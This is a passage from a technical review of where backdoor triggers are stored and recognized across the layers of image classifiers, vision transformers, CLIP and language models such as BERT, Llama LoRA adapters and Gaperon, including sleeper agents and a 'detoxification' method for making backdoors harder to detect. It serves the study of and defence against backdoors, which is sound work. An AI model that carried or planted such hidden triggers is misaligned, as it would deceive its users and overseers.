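Zhuang and colleagues found a single critical layer in a small convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing images. Replacing any other layer of the backdoored network with its clean version hardly affected the attack. Copying the critical layer from the backdoored network into the clean one made the clean network respond to the trigger, but copying in all the other layers together did not.

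The critical layer is labeled fc1 and is apparently the first of the network's two fully connected layers. If so, it holds about 98% of the network's weights, based on the published layer sizes, so the backdoor is concentrated in one layer but not in a small part of the network.

In ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the final linear layer, which computes the class scores, was critical with each of three patch shapes (a square, an apple and a watermark) and when the analysis was repeated with different initial weights. Size can't explain this, because the layer has only 5,120 of the network's roughly 11 million weights. The other critical layers varied with the shape of the trigger.

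Across several architectures, critical layers made up a small share of the total and were more often deep than shallow. In DenseNet, EffNet and ResNet, they were mainly convolutional weights and one fully connected layer. Offsets were never critical. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that deep layers are critical more often because they learn more complex features. The final layer may also be an easy place to attach a backdoor, because a small change to one class's weights is enough to link an existing feature to that class.

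The type of trigger mattered more than the shape of the patch. The table gives their results for ResNet-18.

| Trigger | Share of layers that were critical | Final linear layer critical? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed pattern | 9% | yes |
| Photo filter (Instagram) | 7% (three convolutional layers) | no |
| Dynamic (patterns made by a generator network) | 41% (17 layers) | not reported |

The percentages fit a total of 41 layers, which is the number of weight arrays in ResNet-18 if batch normalization layers are counted separately and biases are left out.

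A dynamic trigger takes many forms, so the network has to learn more than one pattern, which could explain why so many layers had to change. The photo-filter backdoor worked without the altered final layer, possibly because the three convolutional layers already gave filtered pictures activations like those of the target class, so a clean final layer assigned them to that class. Zhuang and colleagues did not test this.

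The difference between 9% and 7% is too small to mean much, because changing only the training settings shifted the number of critical layers by more. Zhuang and colleagues varied the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, and the number of epochs, or passes through the data. The table shows how many of ResNet-18's 62 layers, counting offsets, were critical.

| Learning rate | 20 epochs | 30 epochs | 40 epochs | 50 epochs |
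|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| 0.05 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |

They conclude that lower learning rates and longer training increase the number of layers, but in the table longer training has an effect only at the lowest learning rate. The dynamic trigger's count of 17 layers is higher than any in the table, so training settings are less likely to explain that result.

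In the Fashion-MNIST network, moving the trigger to another part of the picture did not change which layer was critical. That is plausible for a fully connected layer, which has a separate weight for every position. Zhuang and colleagues contrast their results with a 2023 study by Maini and colleagues, who rewound single layers to an earlier state of training and found that no particular layers were responsible for memorizing noisy examples. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that a backdoor needs fewer changes because it links one trigger to one label, while each noisy example is hard to learn in its own way.

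### Other architectures

Measuring activations can single out different layers than measuring weights. *InverTune* (2025) scored the layers of models trained to match images with text by how strongly the backdoor affected their activations, and selected those scoring more than one standard deviation above the mean. These were the final layer in ResNets and the fourth and fifth blocks in a 12-block vision transformer, with scores of 0.378 and 0.361 for the two blocks against a threshold of 0.330.

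Poisoning didn't necessarily change the weights of those two blocks. In the cat-and-dog network with the ready-made square unit, activations differ from layer 1 on, although only layer 4's weights have changed. InverTune's scores also vary gradually from block to block, from 0.097 in the first to 0.378 in the fourth and 0.137 in the last, so the threshold makes the blocks look more sharply divided than they are.

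Results for text classifiers differed from those for image classifiers. In BERT and its smaller relative DistilBERT, Zhuang and colleagues found critical layers among the attention weights nearer the output and among the linear layers of various blocks, but the final linear layer was not one of them. *Backdoor Token Unlearning* (2025) examined the parameters in BERT's five lowest layers that changed more than average during backdoor training, using an inserted word and a syntax trigger. Only changes in the word-embedding layer were closely related to the backdoor. That layer is a table with a separate row for every possible trigger word. Image classifiers have no counterpart to it, so an attacker has no equally direct place to store the trigger.

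### Placing the changed weights on purpose

If training determines where the backdoor is stored, then restricting training to one layer should move it. LoRA adapters make this easy to test in language models. An adapter freezes the original weight matrix W and adds a small trained correction BA, so the layer computes with W + BA. B and A are narrow matrices, and their shared inner dimension r, the rank, limits the range of corrections the adapter can learn.

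Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, put adapters at different layers and measured how well poisoned examples separated from clean ones. Their triggers were the rare token "cf" and the phrase "Important update:". They combined four measures (a probe's AUC, its accuracy, a distance between probability distributions and the size of the weight change), rescaled each so that the lowest value in the experiment became 0 and the highest 1, and averaged them. At rank 16, the scores were:

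| Layer with the adapter | Separability score |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.27 |
| 9 | 0.07 |
| 21 | 0.79 |
| 27 | 0.74 |

At layer 21, changing the rank between 8 and 32 made much less difference, with scores between 0.61 and 0.79.

The depth at which a backdoor shows thus shifts with the attacker's choice of layer. But as with the earlier probes of LoRA adapters, the measurement moved with the adapter, so it doesn't show where a given model first needs the trigger. Because of the rescaling, 0.07 means only that layer 9 did nearly worst among the settings tried, not that the groups were almost indistinguishable there. The larger weight changes at later layers also count towards the score.

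The same paper contains better evidence on what the changed weights do. For adapters at layer 21 of Llama-3.2-3B, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues took the strongest direction in the correction to the attention output and listed the 20 tokens it favoured most. They recorded the position of the first token that begins the attacker's word, "HACKED", or 21 if there was none. The average position was 21.0 for harmless adapters. For poisoned adapters, it was 20.35 when 1% of the training data was poisoned, 9.59 at 3% and 4.75 at 5%.

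At higher poisoning rates, the weights at layer 21 partly encode the attacker's answer. The adapter can't have changed any layer below it, so any information about "cf" that reaches layer 21 comes from frozen weights, much as the frozen filters of Abad and colleagues passed on the square. An adapter at layer 3 would receive input processed by fewer layers, but it would have more layers above it to pass on its signal.

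### Why single swaps can mislead

Step 2 of layer substitution changes one layer at a time, so it can miss a backdoor that the network stores twice, as in the cat-and-dog network with two square units. If two layers of a ResNet-18 each hold such a unit, replacing either layer with its clean version leaves the other layer's unit working. Both layers then get Δ = 0, the same as layers that have nothing to do with the backdoor.

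The reverse direction helps only partly. Either of the two layers would activate the backdoor in a clean network, but the ranking doesn't prioritize them, so the procedure may copy in several irrelevant layers first. Since it never removes a layer, those end up on the list of critical ones. Swapping layers in pairs would find the duplicates, but it would take 820 tests for the 41 weight layers of ResNet-18. Swapping triples would take 10,660.

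Backdoors in language models can be spread out in this way. *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) studied backdoors that appear only when someone compresses a model by rounding its weights. It corrected for the rounding in one third of Gemma-2B's 18 blocks at a time. The ASR fell steadily as the correction grew stronger, whether the corrected blocks were early, middle or late. All three groups therefore contributed to the backdoor, which a list of the few most critical layers would not show.

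The opposite error is to blame a layer for a failure unrelated to the trigger. Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning*, observe that moving layers from a backdoored network into a clean one often lowers both clean accuracy and the attack success rate. They give two reasons. The transplanted layer was trained on poisoned data and relies on features that the clean network doesn't produce. Each layer also depends on the output of earlier layers, so replacing even one can disrupt the rest.

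Swapping a clean layer into a backdoored network can also damage the network. If the network ends up guessing among ten classes, the ASR drops to about 10%, as it would if the swap had removed the backdoor. The ranking by Δ uses only the ASR, so it doesn't show which of these happened. Measuring clean accuracy after every swap would distinguish them, because removing only the backdoor leaves clean accuracy nearly unchanged. A further control would be to train a second clean network for a little longer from the same starting point and swap its layers into the first, which would show how much damage ordinary differences between layers do.

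Layers also differ in size and in how much poisoning changed them, so exchanging whole layers doesn't compare like with like. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) tested this on a LoRA backdoor in a language model with 24 layers by removing part of the adapter's weights in selected places. Editing only the MLPs brought the ASR to 0%, and editing only the attention weights left it at 46.2%, which seems to put the backdoor in the MLPs. But the MLP edit had changed the weights about seven times as much. The paper then scaled every edit to the size of the attention edit:

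| Weights edited | ASR, % |
|---|---|
| None | 60.4 |
| Late layers (16 to 23) | 12.5 |
| All layers | 19.6 |
| MLPs only | 30.4 |
| Attention only | 46.2 |
| Middle layers (8 to 15) | 66.7 |
| Early layers (0 to 7) | 70.8 |

With edits of equal size, the late layers mattered most, and the advantage of the MLPs shrank. Editing only the early or middle layers raised the attack success rate (ASR) above its level with no edit, and the share of clean inputs that produced the attacker's response rose from 8.3% to 66.7%. The paper attributes this to damaged general representations, which let the memorized response take over. Foroughi and colleagues found the same mismatch, but with the opposite effect on the ASR. Someone who measured only how far the ASR fell would have concluded that the early layers had nothing to do with the backdoor, when editing them had disrupted the whole model.

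## Whether local triggers are recognized earlier than global, style and semantic ones

Many people expect the depth of recognition to follow from the kind of trigger, so that a network recognizes a small patch in its early layers and a photo filter, a style or a smile in its late ones. Some of the results so far don't fit. Tang and colleagues could decode biblical style from layers 0 to 4 of RoBERTa, and the VGG-16 of Kaya and colleagues changed its answer to a white square only late in its computation. In the ResNet-18 of Zhuang and colleagues, patch backdoors needed an altered final layer and the photo-filter backdoor did not. The expectation rests on an argument with four steps:

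1. Early layers compute simple features of small regions, and later layers combine them into wide and abstract features.
2. A patch is small and simple.
3. A trigger that covers the whole image, or that consists of a style or a meaning, requires wide or abstract features.
4. Networks therefore recognize patches early and the other triggers late.

The description of early and late layers is roughly right for convolutional networks. But the conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that a network recognizes a trigger at the first layer that can. The late switch in the VGG-16 suggests that training doesn't reward such early recognition. The claims about patches and image-wide triggers also have exceptions.

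### How much of the image a layer can see

The receptive field of a unit is the part of the input that can influence it. With 3×3 filters, a unit in the first convolutional layer has a receptive field 3 pixels wide, and every further layer adds one pixel on each side. After n layers, the width is

r = 1 + 2n.

CIFAR-10 images are 32 pixels wide. Fifteen layers cover a width of 31 pixels, so a network needs 16 to span the image. It would need 112 to span a photograph 224 pixels wide.

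Real networks cover the whole image in fewer layers because they shrink it, either by pooling or by moving the filters two pixels at a time (a stride of 2). After one halving, neighbouring units are two input pixels apart, so a 3×3 filter widens the receptive field by 4 pixels instead of 2. After two halvings, it adds 8. In the standard VGG-16, the receptive field is 5 pixels wide after two convolutional layers, 14 after four and 32 after six. A trigger that required a view of an entire 32-pixel-wide image would therefore be unrecognizable before the sixth of 16 layers, a relative depth of 0.38.

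A vision transformer has no such limit, because its first attention layer can already relate any two patches of the image. For these models, the only argument that local triggers are recognized earlier is that the other kinds are more abstract.

A unit may need a receptive field larger than the trigger to recognize it. A 3×3 white square fits into a first-layer window, but a filter that sees only those nine pixels responds just as strongly to a white wall. To tell them apart, a unit has to see the darker pixels around the square, which takes two layers. Some patches, such as the one-class patch in the experiments of Le and colleagues, require much more, because the network also has to work out what the picture shows.

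### Image-wide triggers that every small region shows

A trigger can cover the whole image and still be easy to notice in a small part of it. BPP, for example, uses only 32 of the usual 256 values in each colour channel. If the values in an ordinary photograph were independent and equally likely, a single pixel would match the reduced palette by chance once in 512 cases, and a block of four pixels once in about 69 billion. Chance matches are more common in real photographs because neighbouring pixels are similar, but a window a few pixels wide still gives strong evidence of the trigger. Simple filters may be bad at checking for exact values, but they could respond to the grain that dithering leaves, which is just as local.

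WaNet is a less obvious case. Within a small region, the warp moves all the pixels by nearly the same amount, so the region still looks like part of a photograph. It is faintly blurred, though, because the attack has to recompute pixel values at in-between positions. That fits Nguyen and Tran's finding that networks learn pixel-level artifacts of the warp unless noise mode prevents it.

A single pixel isn't enough to detect a colour filter, since orange pixels also occur in ordinary photographs. A network can detect the filter by averaging over a wider area, without computing anything abstract. Suppose that a trigger shifts some measurement by 0.2 standard deviations in every image patch. One patch gives an AUC of 0.56. A vision transformer usually cuts its input into 196 patches, and if these vary independently, their average shifts by 0.2 × √196 = 2.8 standard deviations, for an AUC of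 0.98.

Much of what people call style also comes down to averages. If filter c produces a grid of H×W activations a_c(i, j), its mean is

μ_c = (1 / HW) Σ a_c(i, j),

and its variance is the average squared distance from that mean. These two numbers say nothing about where anything is in the picture, but over many filters they capture its palette, contrast and texture. A first-layer filter that responds to orange will have a high mean on sunset pictures, whatever else they show.

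The original argument applies better to the Blended trigger. If the attacker mixes a faint drawing of Hello Kitty into the image, one region contains part of an ear and another contains part of a bow, so the network has to detect different features in different places, though each piece is small and fairly simple.

### A sunset style learned as a colour shift

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, studied what networks learn from a style trigger. They trained a CycleGAN, an image generator that translates between two sets of pictures without matched pairs, on 250 sunset photographs and a tenth of the ordinary training images. The generator makes any picture look as if it were taken at sunset, and the pixels it changes differ from picture to picture. Six CIFAR-10 and GTSRB classifiers poisoned with these images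 had attack success rates of at least 97.8%, and their clean accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

In an example that Cheng and colleagues describe, ordinary poisoning with sunset images taught the networks to recognize the images' purplish tint rather than sunsets. The tint alone was enough for high training accuracy, and a simple filter that made pictures purplish also activated the backdoor. According to Cheng and colleagues, easy features of this kind strongly change a small number of neurons in the lower layers.

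They wanted a backdoor that is harder to find, so they developed a procedure, which they call detoxification, to stop the network from relying on simple features:

1. Compare each neuron's activation on ordinary images and on their sunset versions. Mark the neuron as compromised if the increase is large both relative to its normal activation and relative to the highest activation in its layer.
2. Train a small generator that alters ordinary images so that a compromised neuron responds strongly, the rest of its layer stays much the same and the network returns the target class.
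3. Add these altered images to the poisoned training set with their correct labels, and retrain.
4. Repeat until the generator can't find another simple feature.

The generator mostly produced colour filters in the first two rounds and something more complex in the third. For a VGG network trained on GTSRB, the number of compromised neurons fell each round, especially in the shallow layers, and the number from which the generator could recover a working trigger fell faster. The attack success rate stayed high throughout.

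The same style can therefore produce a shallow backdoor or a more complex one in the same architecture, depending on what training permits. The detoxified backdoor may also be deep, but this is less certain. Cheng and colleagues say that the compromised neurons move to higher layers, but their counts mainly show that these neurons become fewer, with the steepest drop in the shallow layers. A neuron counts as compromised only if its own activation rises a lot, so the counts would miss a sunset signal spread thinly over many shallow neurons. A probe on the shallow layers could check for such a signal.

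Image-wide filters also disrupt networks that have no backdoor. Before poisoning, the three GTSRB classifiers labelled at least 96% of ordinary images correctly, but only 16% to 42% of images with an Instagram filter. A large distance between filtered and unfiltered images at some layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer recognizes a trigger.

### One direction per backdoor in vision transformers

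Karayalçin and colleagues compared more trigger types than most layer-by-layer studies. They used backdoored 12-layer vision transformers from BackdoorBench, a public collection. The models had been trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 or Tiny ImageNet at poisoning rates of 1%, 5% and 10%. The triggers were the BadNets patch, Blended, WaNet, SSBA, BPP, input-aware patterns and TrojanNN, a fixed patch designed to activate chosen neurons. Not every trigger was available for every data set.

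Written out for N training images x, the mean difference that serves as their backdoor direction at layer l is

r_l = (1 / N) Σ ( h_l(T(x)) − h_l(x) ).

They added this vector to clean images and measured the attack success rate. They also subtracted it from triggered images and measured the recovered accuracy, the share of those images that the network then labelled correctly. They did both with the [CLS] token alone and with all tokens at once. To summarize each network by a single layer, they chose the one where the sum of attack success rate and recovered accuracy rose most from the previous layer.

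The table gives averages, in percent, for the 33 networks whose backdoors worked on at least 90% of triggered images.

| Intervention | Attack success rate | Triggered images labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7 | 2.1 |
| Direction added to or subtracted from [CLS] | 67.6 | 21.3 |
| Direction added to or subtracted from all tokens | 93.7 | 53.8 |
| Direction removed from the weights | 6.7 | 64.7 |

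In the rows for steering, the attack success rate is the share of clean images that the added direction flipped to the target class. For the last row, Karayalçin and colleagues edited the weight matrices instead:

W_new = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W,

where r̂ is the chosen direction scaled to length 1. The edit removes the part along r̂ from everything the matrix writes. If r̂ is (0.6, 0.8) and a layer would write (1, 2), the part along r̂ has length 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2. The edited matrix writes (1, 2) − 2.2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (−0.32, 0.24), which has no component in that direction.

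This barely lowered clean accuracy, from 82.8% to 82.0%. Most of the remaining 6.7% comes from Blended on CIFAR-100. One of those networks, poisoned at 5%, still gave the target class for 53.9% of triggered images, down from 99.5%. Every other attack fell below 5%, including Blended on CIFAR-10, so the trigger type alone can't explain the exception. Recovered accuracy stayed below clean accuracy at least partly because the triggers distort the images.

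In nearly all of these networks, the backdoor depends on a single direction in the residual stream. We can't infer its depth from this, because the edit covers the initial embedding and the output of every attention step and MLP. The evidence on depth comes from steering one layer at a time.

### Why steering every token can mislead

When Karayalçin and colleagues steered all tokens, steering worked from the earliest layers for fixed triggers, including Blended. For WaNet, BPP and the input-aware patterns, steering early layers did not reach the backdoor's ordinary success rate. One could take this as evidence that networks recognize patches early and warps late.

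But steering every token at the first layers is almost the same as pasting the trigger into the picture. Take the Blended trigger, which replaces an image x with αk + (1 − α)x. The change is α(k − x), and its average over many images is α(k − x̄), where x̄ is the average image. The transformer's first step is a linear map from pixels to tokens, so adding the direction there has exactly the same effect as feeding the network

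x + α(k − x̄).

A real triggered image would be x + α(k − x). With α = 0.2, the two differ by a fifth of the difference between x and the average image, so the network receives nearly the image the attacker would have sent. The layers above can then recognize the trigger themselves, even if they do so only at layer 12. The test is therefore about as uninformative as replacing all of a layer's activations.

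When the trigger is a warp, the average difference between triggered and clean embeddings is close to zero because the changes cancel out across photographs. Steering would fail there even if a first-layer unit could detect every warped image. It starts to work only once the network has turned distortions that differ between images into a shared signal, whereas a fixed patch gives the same signal in every image from the start.

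The Blended trigger covers the whole image but behaves like the BadNets patch in this test, so the deciding factor here is whether the trigger looks the same in every picture.

### Which triggers reach the [CLS] token first

Steering [CLS] alone is more informative, because the trigger reaches this token only through attention. Here the order reverses, and WaNet, SSBA and BPP, whose triggers spread over the whole image, reach [CLS] in earlier layers than the static triggers (the patches and Blended). SSBA reaches it around layers 5 to 6 of 12, a relative depth of 0.42 to 0.5.

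Karayalçin and colleagues repeated the test with two other transformers, DeiT-S and Swin-S, on Tiny ImageNet with the BadNets patch and WaNet. Swin-S has no [CLS] token, so they used the average over all tokens. Steering this summary worked only in the final few layers for BadNets, but from around the middle for WaNet. Steering all tokens again gave the opposite order, working from the earliest layers for BadNets and only from a few layers in for WaNet. To get strong enough backdoors, they had to fine-tune for 20 epochs with WaNet and 5 with BadNets, and the longer training may account for some of the difference.

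Another experiment by Karayalçin and colleagues helps locate the signal. They made adversarial examples, which are images with changes too small to notice, computed from the network's gradients to cause a wrong answer. They started from clean images, changed each colour value by at most 8 of 255 steps, and tracked those the network assigned to the target class. They measured the cosine similarity between the resulting change in [CLS] and the backdoor direction. The table gives the averages at a poisoning rate of 10%.

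| Layer | BadNets, CIFAR-100 | WaNet, CIFAR-100 | BPP, CIFAR-100 | SSBA, Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.01 | −0.11 | 0.23 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| 6 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| 7 | 0.08 | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

None of these images contained the trigger, but for WaNet, BPP and SSBA, the changes that led to the target class pushed [CLS] along the backdoor direction from layer 6 on. These networks must therefore have a route from the image to that direction by that layer. The low values for BadNets are weak evidence of where the network recognizes the patch, because changes of 8 steps can't imitate a bright square. The jump is less sharp on CIFAR-10, where the similarity rose from 0.02 at layer 5 to 0.58 at layer 8 for BPP and reached only 0.23 for WaNet.

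The weights give a further hint, because an early layer's output can stay in the residual stream until the end and directly raise the score of one class. Karayalçin and colleagues compared the weights of the first few layers with the classifier's weights for each class, without using any images, and looked for a class with unusually strong alignment. This easily exposed the target class for WaNet and BPP, was often borderline for SSBA, and failed for patches such as TrojanNN.

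Their explanation is that WaNet, SSBA and BPP make small changes that each token can detect separately, while the other triggers require detectors that depend on position. This would explain why Blended is recognized late even though it covers the image, and it agrees with the calculation for BPP's reduced palette. They didn't test this explanation. A patch also changes only one or a few tokens, which [CLS] has to find among all the others, and that alone could cause the delay. The network may also be under less pressure to pass on a strong signal early if the signal will still be available at layer 10.

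Changing how much of the image a trigger covers, while keeping the same kind of trigger, would separate some of these possibilities. If an attacker stamped a small square into every image patch, each token could detect it separately, and under Karayalçin and colleagues' explanation the trigger should reach [CLS] early. A warp confined to one corner would test whether the number of affected tokens matters. If it does, the corner warp should reach [CLS] later than a warp of the whole image.

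### Patch backdoors in CLIP

Studies of CLIP also find the effects of patch triggers in late layers. *A Closer Look at Backdoor Attacks on CLIP* splits the final representation of an image into the contributions of individual image patches, attention heads and MLPs. Local patch triggers mainly affected attention heads, mostly in the last layer, while triggers that perturb the whole image mainly affected MLPs in several late layers. Some heads in the last layer kept their normal roles, such as responding to colour or location.

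*Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) compares two classifiers built on CLIP, one fine-tuned on clean CIFAR-10 images and the other on images poisoned with BadNets. It uses the TEXTSPAN algorithm to describe in words the concepts each attention head captures. Adding the trigger to an image left these concepts largely unchanged in the clean classifier but changed them in the backdoored one, mostly in later layers. The paper concludes that the attack primarily influences high-level abstractions and decision-making.

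This kind of decomposition measures what each component adds directly to the final representation. An early head that detects the square and passes this on to a late head adds little directly, so the method tends to attribute the backdoor to late layers whatever the trigger. In the cat-and-dog network, for example, it would attribute the backdoor to layer 4 alone. Comparing patches with image-wide perturbations is more useful because both were analyzed with the same method, and the comparison gives no sign that the patches act earlier.

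### Triggers that MISA could find only inside the network

The best support for the expected order comes from a method for detecting triggered images while a network is in use. Kiourti, Li and colleagues (2021), in *MISA*, tested it on 409 backdoored networks trained on handwritten digits, clothing images, CIFAR-10 or GTSRB. The method relies on attributions, which estimate how much each part of the input contributed to the prediction. One standard definition, called integrated gradients, is

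IG_i = (x_i − b_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F_y(b + α(x − b)) / ∂x_i dα,

where b is a baseline such as a black image and F_y is the score of the predicted class y. It moves gradually from the baseline to the real image and adds up how strongly the score reacts to pixel i along the way. The same can be done with the activations of an inner layer in place of pixels. For the experiments, Kiourti and colleagues used DeepSHAP, another attribution method.

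For a given layer, the method has three steps:

1. Compute the attributions of the pixels or activations for the predicted class.
2. Pass them to a detector that has seen only the attributions of clean images and flags unusual ones.
3. If it flags the image, take the activations whose attributions exceed the mean by more than two standard deviations. Insert them into 100 clean images from other classes, and reject the input if at least half of these images switch to its predicted class.

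MISA's third step is an intervention, so the method can succeed at a layer only if a fairly small set of activations there carries the trigger's effect from one image to another. Kiourti and colleagues start with the pixels and move up through the layers until they find a trigger. The table compares the results from pixels alone with those from inner layers, in percent.

| Trigger | Caught from pixels | Caught from inner layers | False alarms, pixels | False alarms, inner layers |
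|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3×3 patch | 93.6 | 99.4 | 2.9 | 12.1 |
| 8×8 patch | 74.3 | 94.0 | 2.2 | 13.1 |
| Patch in the centre | 68.1 | 89.1 | 2.9 | 13.7 |
| Scattered single pixels | 67.8 | 97.6 | 1.6 | 13.4 |
| Noise over the whole image | 85.4 | 89.3 | 5.3 | 21.6 |
| Instagram filter | 0.3 | 94.0 | 0.6 | 15.4 |
| Smooth pattern over the whole image | 0.0 | 98.8 | 0.0 | 9.3 |

MISA detected almost no photo-filter or smooth-pattern triggers from the pixels. A filter changes every pixel a little, so no small set of pixels accounts for the prediction, and copying a few of them into another picture doesn't reproduce the effect. But noise over the whole image was easier to detect from the pixels than a large or central patch. Detection also depends on the attribution method. With a black baseline, a black pixel has x_i − b_i = 0 and gets no attribution. Kiourti and colleagues blame this baseline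 for much of the effect of a trigger's position in greyscale images.

"Inner" also covers very early layers. Kiourti and colleagues ran the method at one layer at a time on 23 GTSRB networks with different types of triggers. Their layer numbers are consistent with counting every operation, including normalization and pooling. If so, the layers correspond to the positions in the second column.

| Layer number | Probable position | Caught, % | False alarms, % |
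|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | after the first convolution | 94.2 | 39.1 |
| 5 | after the second | 95.0 | 23.7 |
| 8 | after the third | 92.1 | 37.9 |
| 12 | after the fourth | 98.9 | 16.0 |
| 15 | after the fifth and last | 90.6 | 31.4 |
| 20 | after the first fully connected layer | 0.2 | 0.0 |

Kiourti and colleagues report that the trigger could be identified from layer 15 in all 23 networks and from layer 20 in none. Layer 1 did about as well as layer 15. If each network counts equally, layer 1 failed completely on at most one, because two complete failures would have capped its average at 91.3%, and its average was higher. The paper doesn't break the figures down by trigger, but if two or more of the networks had photo filters or smooth patterns as triggers, the activations after a single convolution were enough to expose at least one of them.

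The failure at layer 20 may come from the transplanting step. Making the detector in step 2 flag more images did not improve the result, which suggests that the inserted activations did not change the labels of other images. The evidence for the target class may already be spread over too many of the layer's 128 units. Kiourti and colleagues also report catching 96.9% of triggered images at the "last activation layer" of GTSRB networks, which conflicts with the result for layer 20 unless they mean the last convolution.

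The results thus support a modest version of the argument. Some image-wide triggers become detectable only after the network has begun to process the pixels, but one or two layers may be enough.

### Semantic triggers

There is little layer-by-layer evidence on triggers that are natural content. In *DEEPSWEEP*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) exclude semantic triggers, such as glasses, green cars and cars with racing stripes, from their defence because these triggers differ fundamentally from added patterns.

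The green car shows why one might expect such triggers to be recognized late. A few pixels are enough to detect green, but a network that responds to green cars and ignores green frogs has to combine the colour with information about the object, which it can't do before some layer distinguishes cars from frogs. If the attacker's cars were the only green things in the training data, however, the network could rely on colour alone. The depth would therefore depend on what else the data contained, as it did for the purplish sunsets.

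Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020), in *FaceHack*, used facial expressions to trigger backdoors in face recognition. They retrained part of Inception V3, a large pretrained image classifier, to recognize people, and relabelled pictures in which a person smiled, arched their eyebrows, narrowed their eyes or slightly opened their mouth. At the higher of their two poisoning rates, the attack success rates were 90%, 70%, 60% and 80% respectively, each measured on only ten triggered test images.

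Sarkar and colleagues then looked for the triggered images in the network's learned representation, close to the output. One method measures the distance between triggered and clean images of the target class along the direction in which the images vary most. For the open mouth, this distance was 16.66, compared with 7.13 between the closest pair of genuine groups. For the smile, it was 1.94, compared with 5.93, so the smile didn't stand out, although its backdoor worked on nine of ten pictures. The network may have merged smiling faces with the target person by that point, or they may never have been far apart under this measure. Deciding between these explanations would require examining earlier layers in the same way.

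Knowing which part of a trigger a backdoored network has learned to detect is hard. Sarkar and colleagues made triggers with a photo app, including a smile filter that changed 78% of the image, so the trigger was both semantic and image-wide. They note that the toothy smile has an excessively white area, which makes it a strong trigger. The network might respond only to this white strip, which is as local and simple as a BadNets patch. A white strip pasted over closed mouths would be a suitable false trigger to test this.

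The closest result for language models is Anthropic's finding that sleeper agents separate dangerous from harmless coding prompts most clearly at about 45% of their depth. That trigger depends partly on the year in the prompt, so the result is little evidence about backdoors that respond to a topic alone. Testing whether the type of trigger affects the depth of recognition would also require a clean network for comparison, because a face classifier may represent smiles, and a language model may represent topics, in the same layers without any backdoor.

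## How token triggers travel through the layers of a language model

To respond to a trigger made of words, a language model must combine the trigger's tokens, carry the result to the last token position, and turn it into the output the attacker chose. These steps can happen at different depths.

Three studies from 2026 trace token triggers through the layers of Gaperon, a family of language models trained mostly on English and French. Gaperon's developers planted two harmless backdoors during pretraining. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models continue an English text in French, and another makes them continue it in German. The attack success rate is as high as 99%, and researchers can measure a change of language much more precisely than a turn towards toxic text.

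### Activation patching

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another and checks whether the behaviour follows. Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, describe three runs:

1. Run the model on a prompt with the trigger and store the activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt in which the trigger no longer works, for example because random noise has replaced the vectors of the trigger tokens.
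3. Repeat the corrupted run, but insert the stored activation at one layer and one token position.

They measure the output by the logit difference LD, the average score of a set of French tokens minus the average score of a set of English ones. The effect of a patch is

recovery = 100 × (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_triggered − LD_corrupted).

In their experiments, the median LD was about 5.5 with the trigger and −0.9 after corruption with noise. A patch that raised LD to 2.3 would therefore recover 3.2/6.4, or 50%, of the trigger's effect. This kind of patch tests whether an activation is enough to bring the French back. Inserting a corrupted activation into the triggered run instead tests whether the activation is necessary for the French output.

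As in other networks, copying a whole layer at once does not reveal the depth at which a language model recognizes its trigger. Kulumba and colleagues found that restoring all the trigger positions together recovered about 100% of the effect from layer 0 onwards. Patching single positions does reveal the depth.

Suppose the trigger is word A directly before word B. The triggered prompt ends in "A B" and the corrupted one in "C B", where C is a neutral word. The first layer's attention copies to B's position the information that the previous word is A, and the layers above read only that position.

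| Stage | Recovery from copying the first word's vector | Recovery from copying the second word's vector |
|---|---|---|
| Token embeddings | 100% | 0% |
| After layer 1 | 0% | 100% |

At the embeddings, the second word is B in both runs, so copying its vector from one run to the other changes nothing. After layer 1, that vector also carries information about the first word. A patching experiment finds the layer where attention moves this information, because the recovery shifts there from the first word's position to the second's.

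### Early formation in three sizes of Gaperon

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, patched Gaperon models with about 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. They ended each of 1,000 English passages with the real trigger or one of ten false triggers of the same token length. They then copied activations from the real-trigger run into the false-trigger run and measured the change in the log probability of the first token of a French or German continuation.

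Lasnier and colleagues report that the trigger signal forms between 7.5% and 25% of the way through the models' layers. In the 8B model, which has 32 layers, it settled at the last trigger token within the first 7.5% to 12.5% of the depth, or by about layer 4, for both languages. In the 24B model it formed in the first four to seven layers. They suggest that recognition may take a fixed number of early layers rather than a fixed share of the network. Three models are too few to confirm this, and the signal formed at a slightly later layer in the largest model than in the 8B.

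The 1B model's German trigger was an exception. Its signal first appeared at an intermediate token of the phrase and reached the last token only at around layer 12. This model appears to have 16 layers, so the relative depth is about 0.75. Lasnier and colleagues think an induction head, an attention head that copies information from earlier in the text, may have moved the signal there. A probe at the last token, where the model produces its output, would have missed that the model had registered part of the trigger well before then.

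They also patched one attention head at a time, replacing its output in the false-trigger run with its average output in the real-trigger runs. They took the ten heads with the largest effect as "trigger heads". For comparison, they looked for "language heads" without using any trigger, by patching from prompts with French context into prompts with English context. To compare two sets of heads A and B, they used the Jaccard index,

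J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|,

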